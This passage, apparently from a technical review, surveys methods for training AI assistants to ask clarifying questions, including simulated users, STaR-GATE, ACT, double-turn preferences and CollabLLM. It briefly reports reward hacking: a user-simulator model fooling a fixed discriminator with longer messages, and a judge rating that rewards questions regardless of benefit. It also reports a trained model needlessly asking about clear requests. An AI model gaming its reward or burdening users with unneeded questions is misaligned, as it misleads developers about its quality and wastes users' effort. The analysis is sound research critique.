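A simulated user who corrects mistakes more often than people do has the opposite effect. Suppose again that switching a wrong ticket reduces the reward by 0.1, but that the ticket is switched only if the user says what was wrong. The plain-prompt user in Ask2Decide withholds the fact 7% of the time, so booking Oregon first has an expected reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.93 × 0.9, or about 0.95. That is the same as asking, so the policy has no reason to ask. People withhold the fact 43% of the time, which lowers the expected reward of booking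 first to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.57 × 0.9, or about 0.85, and makes asking clearly better.

This calculation exaggerates the difference, because a policy that gets a bare "no, that's wrong" can ask what the problem is. In Ask2Decide, the final plans were almost as good with people as with the plain-prompt user (7.6% were impossible to carry out, against 6.1% with the plain-prompt user). The first plans were worse with the plain-prompt user (48.5%, against 32.9% with people), possibly because people gave slightly more facts per reply.

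An over-cooperative simulated user can also make questions seem unnecessary. If it writes its own opening message and includes most of the goal, a question about the city will earn no reward because the answer is already in the message.

An over-cooperative simulated user can teach a policy to ask too much or too little, depending on whether the simulated user is most generous in its opening message, its answers or its corrections. Developers should therefore measure these three separately, because they can't predict from a single index of realism which error the policy will learn.

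### Training a model to play the user

Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 to combine the strengths of prompted and fine-tuned users. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the user side of WildChat and then trained it with GRPO. The reward for a conversation is

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts talking like an assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's details that the model states. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after stating every detail and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier, called the discriminator, classifies the user's messages as written by a real person.

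The discriminator needs regular retraining because the user model is learning to fool it. Against a fixed discriminator, the model learned within 75 training steps to write much longer messages and take fewer turns, which earned the full naturalness reward without sounding any more human. Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on a mixture of real conversations and the model's recent and older ones, so that each new trick soon stopped working. With retraining, 71.8% of conversations passed as human, compared with 42.0% with no naturalness reward and only 11.3% with a fixed discriminator.

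These figures make UserLM-2.0 look somewhat better than it is, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors judges it real. A detector trained on UserLM-2.0's messages gave them an average 9% chance of being real, down from 25% for the same model before reinforcement learning. The training greatly improved how well the model kept to its goal, but also made its style more recognisable. When the model had seven details to convey, only 13% of its conversations were valid.

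*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge instead. The judge is given a user's earlier messages and two possible next replies, one real and one generated. It outputs a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is obviously the person's) to 7 (the generated reply obviously is). The reward is (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6. The cap at 5 removes any incentive for the simulator to seem more human than the real person, a form of reward hacking seen in early experiments. Previous methods rewarded similarity to the real reply, even though the person could have said many other things.

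In a test, 360 participants mistook the generated chat reply for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on similarity. The two models showed no clear difference on Reddit discussions (50% and 52%). Gul and colleagues got poor results when they used language models to judge naturalness, and at most 24.5% of conversations passed. The difference may be due to the cap, or to Wang and colleagues' judge rating single replies rather than whole conversations. Wang and colleagues' model also imitates a particular person's way of talking, which would make the answer to "Oregon or Maine?" more lifelike but not necessarily right.

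*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the amount and variety of data. The team collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, including chats, role-play and psychology experiments. When a conversation had no background, they generated a description of the speaker from its first 60%, so that the description couldn't give away the ending. They trained a base model on this data, used reinforcement learning to make a specialist for each of 23 tasks, and then trained one model to imitate the specialists. The final 8-billion-parameter model was best or joint best on 8 of the 23 tasks. On τ-bench, it scored 93.2 for error reaction, close to the human score of 93.5. When Phan and colleagues tested it on their shorter version of the index, it scored 80.4, ahead of every prompted model.

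MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues' own simulated user, first learns from much the same conversations, then from 2,155 more in which users had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. It writes a private thought before each message. The last stage of training rewards it for acting out 13 awkward behaviours that the researchers found in those conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, which a good clarifying question could uncover. Another was refusing to answer a clarifying question or answering only part of it. A third of the practice conversations contain no assigned behaviour, so the model also learns to act like an ordinary user.

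MIMESIS scored about the same as OdysSim's model on the shorter index (80.2 against 80.4), but it reproduced the tasks' difficulty more accurately. With MIMESIS, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by 0.069 on average, compared with 0.135 for OdysSim and 0.188 for GPT-5.5. The doubt about which agent served the human customers also applies to these figures.

### Whether policies learn more from a better simulated user

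The results for UserLM-2.0, Turing rewards and OdysSim describe the simulated users themselves. Developers care more about the trained assistants, and Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on those in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and judges, changing only the simulated user. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

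The assistant trained with a prompted user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training achieved nothing that people noticed. The assistant trained with SFTUser-14B, a fine-tuned user, won 58.1%, even though only 14% of that user's conversations were valid in Gul and colleagues' test. A simulated user can evidently be useful for training even if it often forgets part of its goal, at least when the task is open-ended writing.

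Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the prompted user. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the assistant trained with the basic prompted user beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Adding real opening messages and varied personas raised this to 61%, but training with the fine-tuned user gave 68%. A larger fine-tuned user, with 32 billion parameters, raised the win rate to 75%, while a larger prompted user brought no significant gain.

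For MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues trained agents in simulated environments and tested them with nine simulated users that weren't used in training. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points, against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they scored higher with all nine. Turning the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes during training raised the average to 31.1. The test users were also language models, so these results don't show that the agents would do better with people.

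Testing with unfamiliar simulated users is still worthwhile. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with the basic prompted user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 and 82.5.

None of these comparisons tests clarifying questions separately. Suh and colleagues' judges rated whole conversations, and on WildBench the fine-tuned user gave no significant advantage over the basic prompted one in maths or coding, where the answer is usually right or wrong. Booking travel to the correct Portland is more like those tasks than like writing a blog post, so a developer training a travel agent can't count on the same gain.

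## Preferring a question by the answer it leads to

Once the tasks and the simulated user are ready, the developer can score the question "Oregon or Maine?" by having the simulated user answer it, letting the model respond, and checking that response. This is the simplest way to score a question by its result because it simulates only one exchange ahead. Two other methods from 2024, STaR-GATE and ACT, also score a question by what follows it.

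### STaR-GATE: imitating the most useful questions

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, collected 550 everyday requests, such as one for a good book to read, and paired them with 110 invented people, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn. GPT-4 could see the description of the person and wrote an ideal response for each pair. The model in training, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, couldn't see the description and had to question a simulated user. Each round of training has three steps:

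1. The model holds ten conversations about each request, with up to three questions in each.
2. The original, untrained model calculates how probable the ideal response is after each conversation. If the user has mentioned the bistro, for example, a response recommending a chef's memoir becomes more probable. The conversation with the highest probability wins.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions from the winning conversations, along with the model's own final responses.

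After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. With two other models simulating the user, the highest rates were 65% and 62%.

When trained without the final responses in step 3, the model lost its ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses didn't work either, because they included personal details that weren't in the conversation, and the model learned to make such details up.

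Better questions explain only part of the 72% win rate. When the original model wrote the responses using the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% after a third round. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to use what the user said.

STaR-GATE also can't teach a model when to ask, because every training conversation contains questions and the program chooses each conversation's length at random. As Li, Wu and Meng point out, the method doesn't give separate credit to each turn, so a useless question can be reinforced because it was in the same conversation as a good one. *TO-GATE* (2025) builds on the same idea but uses DPO, which also learns from the worse conversations.

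### ACT: contrasting a question with an answer

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, trained models directly on the choice between asking and answering. Their method, ACT (action-based contrastive self-training), starts from conversations in which each turn is labeled with the right action. In one example from the PACIFIC dataset, a user asks for a company's total liabilities, but the financial table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The better reply in the DPO pair asks which year the user means, while the worse reply, written by Gemini Ultra, answers immediately. When a request is clear, the better reply is the answer and the worse one is a question.

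During training, the policy also writes its own reply, which replaces one of the two replies in the pair. If it asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply becomes the worse one. If it chooses the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the policy gives an answer, and the program compares that answer with the correct one. A question such as "Which year?" counts as the better reply only if the policy later gives the right figure.

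Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, using 50 training conversations from PACIFIC. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's output that was right with the share of the right output that the model produced. The first column averages the F1 for asking and the F1 for answering, so the two actions count equally.

| Training method | Choosing to ask or answer | Answers after a question |
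|---|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset's replies | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| Adding the policy's own replies | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Adding simulated continuations (full ACT) | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Using simulated continuations in training barely affected when the model chose to ask a question, but it raised the quality of the model's later answers by 7 points. The model learned to ask questions whose answers it could use, or to make better use of the user's replies.

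ACT's advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 50 conversations, 43.6% of the ACT-trained model's database queries returned the right result, compared with 21.9% after plain imitation. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%.

The labels are the method's main weakness. If the dataset marks a request as clear, a question about it is never preferred, even if it would have led to a better answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be wrong. Double-turn preferences don't use the labels and are based on the results instead.

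### Double-turn preferences, step by step

Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions that people had typed into Google and annotators had answered. When annotators gave different answers, they had often read the question differently. For example, the answer to "When did the queen became queen of england?" depends on whether the queen is Victoria, Anne or Elizabeth II. The method treats each recorded answer as the hidden goal of a separate user who typed the same words.

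1. The researchers fine-tune a model on 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4, so that it can ask questions at all.
2. For each new request, this model writes six possible clarifying questions, and a second model writes one direct answer.
3. A simulated user replies to each clarifying question once for every hidden goal.
4. An answering model reads the request, the clarifying question and the reply, and gives each user a final answer.
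5. The program scores each clarifying question by the share of users who got exactly the answer they expected. With *k* users, expected answers *y*ᵢ and final answers *ŷ*ᵢ, the score is (1/*k*) Σ EM(*ŷ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where EM (exact match) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that every user receives the same answer.
6. The reply with the higher score becomes the better one in a DPO pair. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

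Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators' part in steps 3 and 5.

### An example with four users

Suppose four people ask for Portland's airport code. Two want PDX, in Oregon, and two want PWM, in Maine. A direct answer of PDX is right for two of them. The question "Oregon or Maine?" leads to the right code for three. The fourth replies "the one near Boston", and the answering model gives the code for Boston.

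| Request | Score of the direct answer | Score of the question | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport code for Portland | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Question |
| Airport code for Portland, Maine | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | Direct answer |

The second request is clear, so asking a question doesn't lead to a better answer, and the tie rule favours answering immediately. Without that rule, training would not favour either reply, and the policy might keep asking about clear requests.

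The tie rule acts like a tiny penalty on each question. A question that helps one user in a hundred still scores higher than a direct answer, although the other 99 have to reply to it without benefiting. An explicit penalty, as in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, would let the developer set a larger one. Ties also occur when neither reply satisfies any user, and then training favours a wrong answer over a useless question. That does little harm in trivia, but an agent that buys tickets should probably not learn the same preference.

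Unlike this example, most training requests have just one simulated user, because only about 10% have more than one distinct answer. When there are several, each distinct answer counts once, however many people would want it. If 70% of people mean Oregon, PDX still scores 0.5 instead of 0.7, which makes asking look better than it should. Some answers count as distinct even though they interpret the request the same way. For the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier, the dataset lists one answer in kilograms and one in pounds, which makes two simulated users.

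### Keeping the answer out of the user's reply

In this method, the simulated user knows the expected answer. If it replied "PWM" to "Oregon or Maine?", the answering model could copy that answer. In the final test, GPT-4 plays the user and has instructions not to state the answer. A filter discards any reply that contains it, and the result counts as wrong. The result also counts as wrong if GPT-4 declines to reply because the question doesn't address the ambiguity.

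During training, a smaller fine-tuned model plays the user instead of GPT-4. It costs less to run, and the switch guards against a policy that has only learned one simulated user's quirks. However, the smaller model learned from GPT-4's replies, so the two are probably more alike than two unrelated models would be.

The filter checks only for the whole answer, so hints get through. One test question is when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out, and the expected answer is August 7, 2013. The policy asked whether the user meant the 2013 film or the 2022 one. GPT-4 replied that it was the 2013 film, though a real person asking for the release date might not have known the year. The model then gave the right date, whereas a model that answered directly had said March 26, 2010.

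Zhang and colleagues present this as a case in which a clarifying question helped with an unambiguous request. It is one of a few chosen examples, so we can't tell from it how common such hints are. But with Llama 2, always asking scored 38.3 on unambiguous requests, compared with 25.4 for answering directly, even though these requests shouldn't need clarification. Hints from a user who knows the answer could explain a good part of the improvement.

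It is safer to give the simulated user the intended question but not its answer, as Li, Wu and Meng do for PACIFIC. If the policy asks which period the user means, the simulated user can reply "as of December 31, 2019", but it doesn't have the figure from the table.

### What the training achieved

The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators looked for other possible interpretations of each question. They found 1,172 to be ambiguous, with 3.7 answers on average. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The table gives the F1 between each system's answers and the answers users expected.

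| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on GPT-4's questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, preferences from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences from the probability of the right answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
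| Asks or answers, fine-tuned only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Among the systems that always ask, double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. All the systems in this comparison chose from the same candidate questions, so the gain comes from picking better ones. But looking ahead may not explain all of the gain, because the double-turn labels also use the correct answers, which the reward model has no access to.

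The system based on the probability of the right answers uses those answers in much the same way as STaR-GATE. Exact matching beat it by only 0.6 points with Llama 3, but by 2.4 with Gemma and 5.6 with Llama 2. Checking the model's actual answers seems to be the better measure, at least when they are short enough to match exactly.

The results for deciding when to ask are much weaker. After double-turn training, the systems that could choose asked for clarification on 56–61% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues report a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when a direct answer was enough, that is, when the question was unambiguous and the model's answer was right. Their method beat the best alternative by 1.8 points for Llama 2, 3.6 for Llama 3 and 4.1 for Gemma, and for the last two the best alternative was choosing at random. These gains are hard to interpret because a direct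 answer was enough for only about one question in ten, so a model that always asked would score roughly 90% on this measure, compared with 59–64% for the trained models.

The trained models' choices matched the annotators' labels about 54% of the time. Random choices matched 51–52% of the time, and calling every question ambiguous would have matched 60% of the time. However, the training teaches a model to ask when asking produces more right answers, not to match the labels. It may not teach the model to ask about an ambiguous question that it can't answer even after clarification.

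Learning both skills at once also seems to have made the questions worse. If a developer chose at random between the Llama 2 model that always asks and the one that always answers, using the first 56% of the time, the average F1 would be 0.56 × 32.8 + 0.44 × 21.1, or about 27.7. The model trained to choose scores 24.3. The random mixture also scores higher for Llama 3 and Gemma. The evidence that double-turn preferences improve what a model asks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve its timing.

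### Where one exchange is too short

A good question scores nothing if the model mishandles the reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on PACIFIC. Training raised the share of ambiguous requests that prompted a question from almost zero to 68% and 71%, but when the models asked, their final answers were right only 18–28% of the time. Some of the wrong answers came from asking about the wrong thing, but others came from misusing a helpful reply, and scoring by the final answer would count those against the question too.

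Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by training a separate model to answer after clarification. When they merged the asking and answering models into one, as a normal assistant would require, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points. The merged models still did better than those trained with the single-turn reward model, but by less than 1 point with Llama 2.

The preferences also become out of date. Zhang and colleagues collected the candidate questions and their results before DPO began, but a question's value changes as the model gets better at guessing or at using replies. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps measuring that value during training. From the same point in a conversation, it runs several continuations in which the agent asks a particular question and several in which the current policy continues unconstrained. The question's value is the difference between the average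 results of the two groups. A small model learns to predict these values and helps choose which questions to try next. In all six comparisons, updating this model throughout training gave better results than freezing it.

DPO also ignores how much better one reply is than the other, which Li, Wu and Meng criticise as a binary signal. A question that satisfies one more user in four than the direct answer does produces the same kind of training pair as a question that satisfies all four when the direct answer satisfies none.

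It isn't clear how well the results apply to current assistants. The three base models were small even in 2024, and they answered from memory, whereas many assistants now search first. Su and Cardie found that giving models retrieved passages made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Exact matching is also unsuitable for a travel plan or an essay, which can be good in many ways. Zhang and colleagues say their method could use a different measure for other tasks, but it would still need a record of what several users wanted.

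The method's most basic restriction is that it allows only one question. Suppose a traveller leaves out both the city and the date. The policy asks about the city, gets a clear answer, and then has to guess the date. If that guess is almost always wrong, asking first and booking immediately both score 0, and the tie rule favours booking immediately. The question about the city was a necessary first step, but it can be rewarded only if the simulation continues for several more turns.

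## Scoring a reply by simulating several more turns

Wu and colleagues designed CollabLLM to reward a question like "Oregon or Maine?" even if the model still has to find out the date before it can book. For each reply the model might give, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, and this is repeated several times. The reply's reward is the average score of these conversations.

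### The multiturn-aware reward

Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* a possible reply, *g* the hidden goal, and *f* the turns that follow the reply. The multiturn-aware reward (MR) is an expectation over those future turns:

MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[*R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*)]

Here *R* is the score of the whole conversation, and E means the average over every way the conversation could continue, weighted by how likely each is. A program can't list every continuation, so it estimates the average from a small random sample. The continuations all start from the same point, so apart from chance, any difference between the rewards of two replies comes from the replies. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the reward as measuring a reply's causal effect on the conversation.

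The conversation score has three parts:

*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success compares the final answer in the conversation with a reference solution, for example by running a program's tests. Tokens are the word fragments that the user has to read and write, and λ is the penalty for each one. The total penalty is capped at 1 so that it can't outweigh the other terms when a conversation is very long. The judge is another language model, which rates how engaging the assistant was on a scale from 0 to 1.

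Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0005 for coding and maths and to 0.0001 for documents, which vary more in length. The penalty therefore reaches its cap at 2,000 tokens in coding and maths, and at 10,000 in documents. Once a conversation passes that length, another unnecessary question doesn't increase the penalty. This matters in maths, where even the most concise model's conversations averaged 2,370 tokens.

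The look-ahead window, *w*, is the maximum number of further turns in each continuation. One turn is a message from the user and the model's reply to it. If *w* is 0, the program scores the reply without simulation. The main experiments used *w* = 2 and three continuations per reply.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Its prompt instructions were to begin with vague or incomplete demands, to make occasional mistakes such as a misspelling or a wrong date, and to end the chat once it was satisfied or the assistant could no longer help.

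### Three continuations of a guess and three of a question

In an invented example, the user asks only for a flight to Portland, but the user's hidden goal is a ticket to Portland, Maine, on Friday. The model can guess ("Booked: Portland, Oregon, tomorrow at 9:00") or ask ("Do you mean Portland in Oregon or in Maine?"). The program simulates the next two turns of each conversation three times, with λ = 0.0005.

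| Rollout | What follows the reply | Task success | Token penalty | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 1 | The user corrects the city, then the day, and the model rebooks each time | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| Guess 2 | The user rejects the ticket and later names the city, but not the day | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Guess 3 | The user rejects two tickets without saying why | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
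| Question 1 | The user chooses Maine, and the model asks for the day before booking | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.94 |
| Question 2 | The user gives both the city and the day, and the model books | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Question 3 | The user chooses Maine, but the model guesses the day and is wrong twice | 0 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The guess averages 0.57 and the question 1.27. Suppose instead that the program scores only the first reply. Neither reply contains the right ticket. The guess uses 20 tokens and the question 40, and the judge rates the guess 0 and the question 0.5.

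| What the score includes | Guess | Question | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0, with the judge | −0.01 | 0.48 | Question |
| *w* = 0, without the judge | −0.01 | −0.02 | Guess |
| *w* = 2, with the judge | 0.57 | 1.27 | Question |
| *w* = 2, without the judge | 0.24 | 0.60 | Question |

Without look-ahead, the question wins only because the judge rates questions highly. With *w* = 2, it also wins on results, because two of the three conversations that follow it end with the right ticket.

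The window *w* has to be long enough for the rollout to reach the booking. With *w* = 1, the first question rollout would stop at "Which day?" and receive no reward for task success. If a request had four missing details and the model asked about them one at a time, *w* would have to be at least 4 for the first question to receive any reward from the booking.

The judge's rating does more harm when the request is clear. If the traveller had specified Maine and Friday, booking immediately might score 1 − 0.02 + 0 = 0.98. Asking "Do you definitely mean Maine?" and then booking might score 1 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.45. Without the judge's rating, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.95, so booking immediately would score higher. A careful judge would give the useless question a low rating, but the token penalty is too small to offset an undeserved high one.

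### Turning the scores into training

The first stage of training used conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant. At each turn, GPT-4o wrote several possible replies and the program ranked them by their multiturn-aware rewards. The program then added the best reply and the first simulated turn after it to the conversation, and repeated the process until the conversation ended. For each of three kinds of task, this produced 500 conversations of about five turns each.

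Wu and colleagues used the scores to train four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) imitates the highest-ranked replies.
- Offline DPO learns from pairs of higher-ranked and lower-ranked replies.
- PPO starts from the SFT model, which then writes its own replies and receives their multiturn-aware rewards.
- Online DPO starts from the offline DPO model and learns from new pairs of that model's own replies.

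The last two should give a better estimate of a question's value. In the GPT-4o conversations, a question gets credit for what GPT-4o can do with the answer, which the smaller model may not be able to do. Using GPT-4o also makes the first two versions harder to interpret, because a small model can improve just by imitating a stronger one. A model trained on GPT-4o's replies without ranking would have been a useful comparison.

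Three continuations give a noisy estimate. Suppose a question leads to the right ticket two thirds of the time and a guess one third of the time. With three continuations of each, the guess will have more successes in about 10% of comparisons, and the two will tie in about 22%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) name the randomness of users' responses as one of the main difficulties in this kind of training in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*.

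In the coding training data, the preferred replies had an average reward of 0.494 and the rejected ones 0.207. Noise in the scores accounts for part of this gap, because the highest of several noisy scores will exceed the others even if all the replies are equally good.

### Results on documents, code and maths

The tests covered the same three kinds of task. For documents, the hidden goals were 100 articles from the website Medium, and the score was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the finished document shares with the original article. For coding, the hidden goals were 600 programming problems, and automatic tests scored the code. For maths, the hidden goals were 200 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard collection, and a language model checked the final answers.

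The two baselines were the ordinary Llama model and the same model with a long prompt telling it to be proactive and ask clarifying questions. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and "interactivity" is a rating by a language model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Coding: pass rate | Coding: interactivity | Maths: accuracy | Maths: interactivity |
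|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama, prompted to be proactive | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the best baseline. This is the average of online DPO's three relative gains, which are 5%, 18% and 32%. The absolute gains are 1.8 points for documents, 2 for coding and 4 for maths. The maths gain comes from 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25, which could easily be due to chance. All four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, which is more encouraging, although these results aren't independent because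 the versions share training data and test problems.

Online DPO also reduced the assistant's output per conversation compared with the prompted model, so the model evidently didn't improve by writing more. Output fell from 2,180 to 2,000 tokens for documents, from 1,510 to 1,310 for coding, and from 2,900 to 2,370 for maths.

Prompting alone produced more than half of online DPO's improvement in BLEU and somewhat less than half of its improvement in coding. The trained models still failed most of the coding and maths tasks. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. A stronger model might gain more from a user's answer because it can do more with it, or gain less if it guesses better or already asks when it should. Later work hasn't settled this. *CollabSciReM* (2026) adapts the method to scientific conversations with a different reward, but it also trains models with only 7 and 8 billion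 parameters.

### What the longer window adds

To test whether looking ahead caused the gains, Wu and colleagues trained models for the document task with six different rewards. Three were immediate: a rating of the reply's helpfulness, its task score, and the full three-part score with *w* = 0. The other three were multiturn-aware rewards with *w* = 1, 2 and 3.

Longer windows generally gave better results, and Wu and colleagues chose *w* = 2 as a compromise between quality and computation. But all six models had BLEU scores between about 36 and 37.3. With only 100 test articles, such a small spread is weak evidence that looking ahead improves the document. The models differed more in conversation length (about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens) and interactivity (54 to 70).

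The experiment also can't show what happens with a window longer than three turns. A question about an article's structure might not help until the final revision, and the conversations averaged about five turns. A short window gives such a question little credit unless it also improves an early draft.

For the request to split a text file into words with NLTK, the question outscored the immediate code by an especially large margin when *w* was 2 or 3, because the model then had enough turns to use the answers and write a function that passed every test.

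A less obvious problem in the same example is that a useless question received the same reward as two useful ones. Besides asking about the tokenizer and error handling, the model asked which version of NLTK the user had. The user didn't know, and the finished function worked without that information, but all three questions were in one reply and so shared its reward. Comparing that reply with an otherwise identical one that left out the version question would reveal that question's effect, but only if the model happened to write both.

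### Rewarding interactivity and then measuring it

The largest gains in the table are in interactivity, but the reward included a rating of interactivity, so we would expect training to raise it. The judge's instructions also favour questions. To earn the top rating, an assistant must ask "all relevant questions", and one that asks few gets the lowest rating. A higher score therefore shows that the model learned to do what the judge's instructions reward, but it provides little evidence about whether users benefited.

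By a rough calculation, the interactivity rating accounts for more than 80% of the total improvement in reward between the untrained model and online DPO on documents. The rating rose by 0.46, while BLEU rose by 0.046 on the reward's scale from 0 to 1 and the token penalty fell by about 0.05. The rating's share is roughly 60% in coding and 75% in maths.

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 46.3% in interactivity over the best baseline. For maths, they compare online DPO's score of 60 with the ordinary Llama model's 44, although the prompted model scored higher, at 46. Using 46 instead lowers the average gain only slightly, to about 44%.

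More importantly, Wu and colleagues report no test of the multiturn-aware reward without the judge's rating. The experiments with different windows all included it, so they can't distinguish questions that improved the result from questions that only raised the rating. On the project's website, Wu and colleagues say that asking isn't always better than answering, and that repeated questions are inefficient if they make no progress. The token penalty and the final result can discourage such questions, but the judge's rating may encourage them.

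In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about training without such a rating. They trained Qwen3-8B on CollabLLM's document task and similar coding and maths tasks. The reward for the whole conversation was task success minus a small penalty for the user's effort. At each turn, the model could ask a question, show the user a draft or submit its last draft. Before showing a draft, it predicted the user's response and, if that was a complaint, revised the draft privately.

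After training, questions made up 32.7% of the model's actions on documents, 2.9% on coding and none on maths. This makes sense because the maths problems were complete and the coding requests left out only a few details, while on document tasks the model did not know most of the intended article. Zeng and colleagues then added a bonus that encouraged the model to keep trying all three actions. With the bonus, the model asked more questions and scored lower on every kind of task.

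They didn't train a version of CollabLLM for comparison, and their model could also find out what was missing by showing a draft and reading the user's response. The experiment therefore can't show how often CollabLLM would ask without the judge. But it shows that a model can learn to keep asking questions when much of the information it needs is missing, even if the reward gives no credit for seeming interactive.

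### Ambiguous and clear questions about short passages

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model trained to ask clarifying questions on one task also asks them on another. They gave the model trained on coding with online DPO questions about short passages from the Abg-CoQA dataset. In one passage, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents, and the grandmother later tucks the child into bed. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because it could be about leaving the zoo or about the grandparents leaving the child.

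| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Answered clear questions directly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| CollabLLM, trained on coding | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

The trained model asked for clarification on more than three times as many of the ambiguous questions. It also did so on about 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The test measured only whether the model asked or answered, not whether its questions were sensible or its answers correct.

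The average in the last column weights the two groups equally, but clear questions are much more common in the dataset. Wu and colleagues' other figures suggest that about 12% of the test questions were ambiguous. In 1,000 questions with that mixture, the untrained model would request clarification on about 20 ambiguous questions and 84 clear ones, and the trained model on about 63 and 244. The share of requests that concerned ambiguous questions would rise only from 19% to 21%, and the share of correct choices overall would fall from about 81% to 70%.

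Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a question inconveniences the user. In the first flight example, asking gained 0.25 on average if the request was ambiguous and lost 0.05 if it was clear. With those values, the extra questions would gain about 11 points and lose about 8 over the 1,000 requests. If each question inconvenienced the user a little more, training would have made the model worse.

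The model became more willing to ask without becoming much more selective. This isn't surprising, because the simulated user was told to start with incomplete demands, so training probably included few clear requests. One of the published system prompts, which describes an assistant that "always asks for clarification rather than making assumptions", may also have contributed. If the trained model still had that prompt during the test and the untrained model didn't, some of the extra questions could come from the prompt.

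Even so, the transfer from code to reading comprehension is a useful result, because it means the model must have learned something in training more general than which details programmers tend to leave out.

### The study with 201 people

The strongest evidence that CollabLLM helps real people comes from a study with 201 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the ordinary Llama model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. They first made notes on their topic, hidden from the assistant, and then had at least eight exchanges with it. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the interaction every three exchanges, and the document and the whole conversation at the end.

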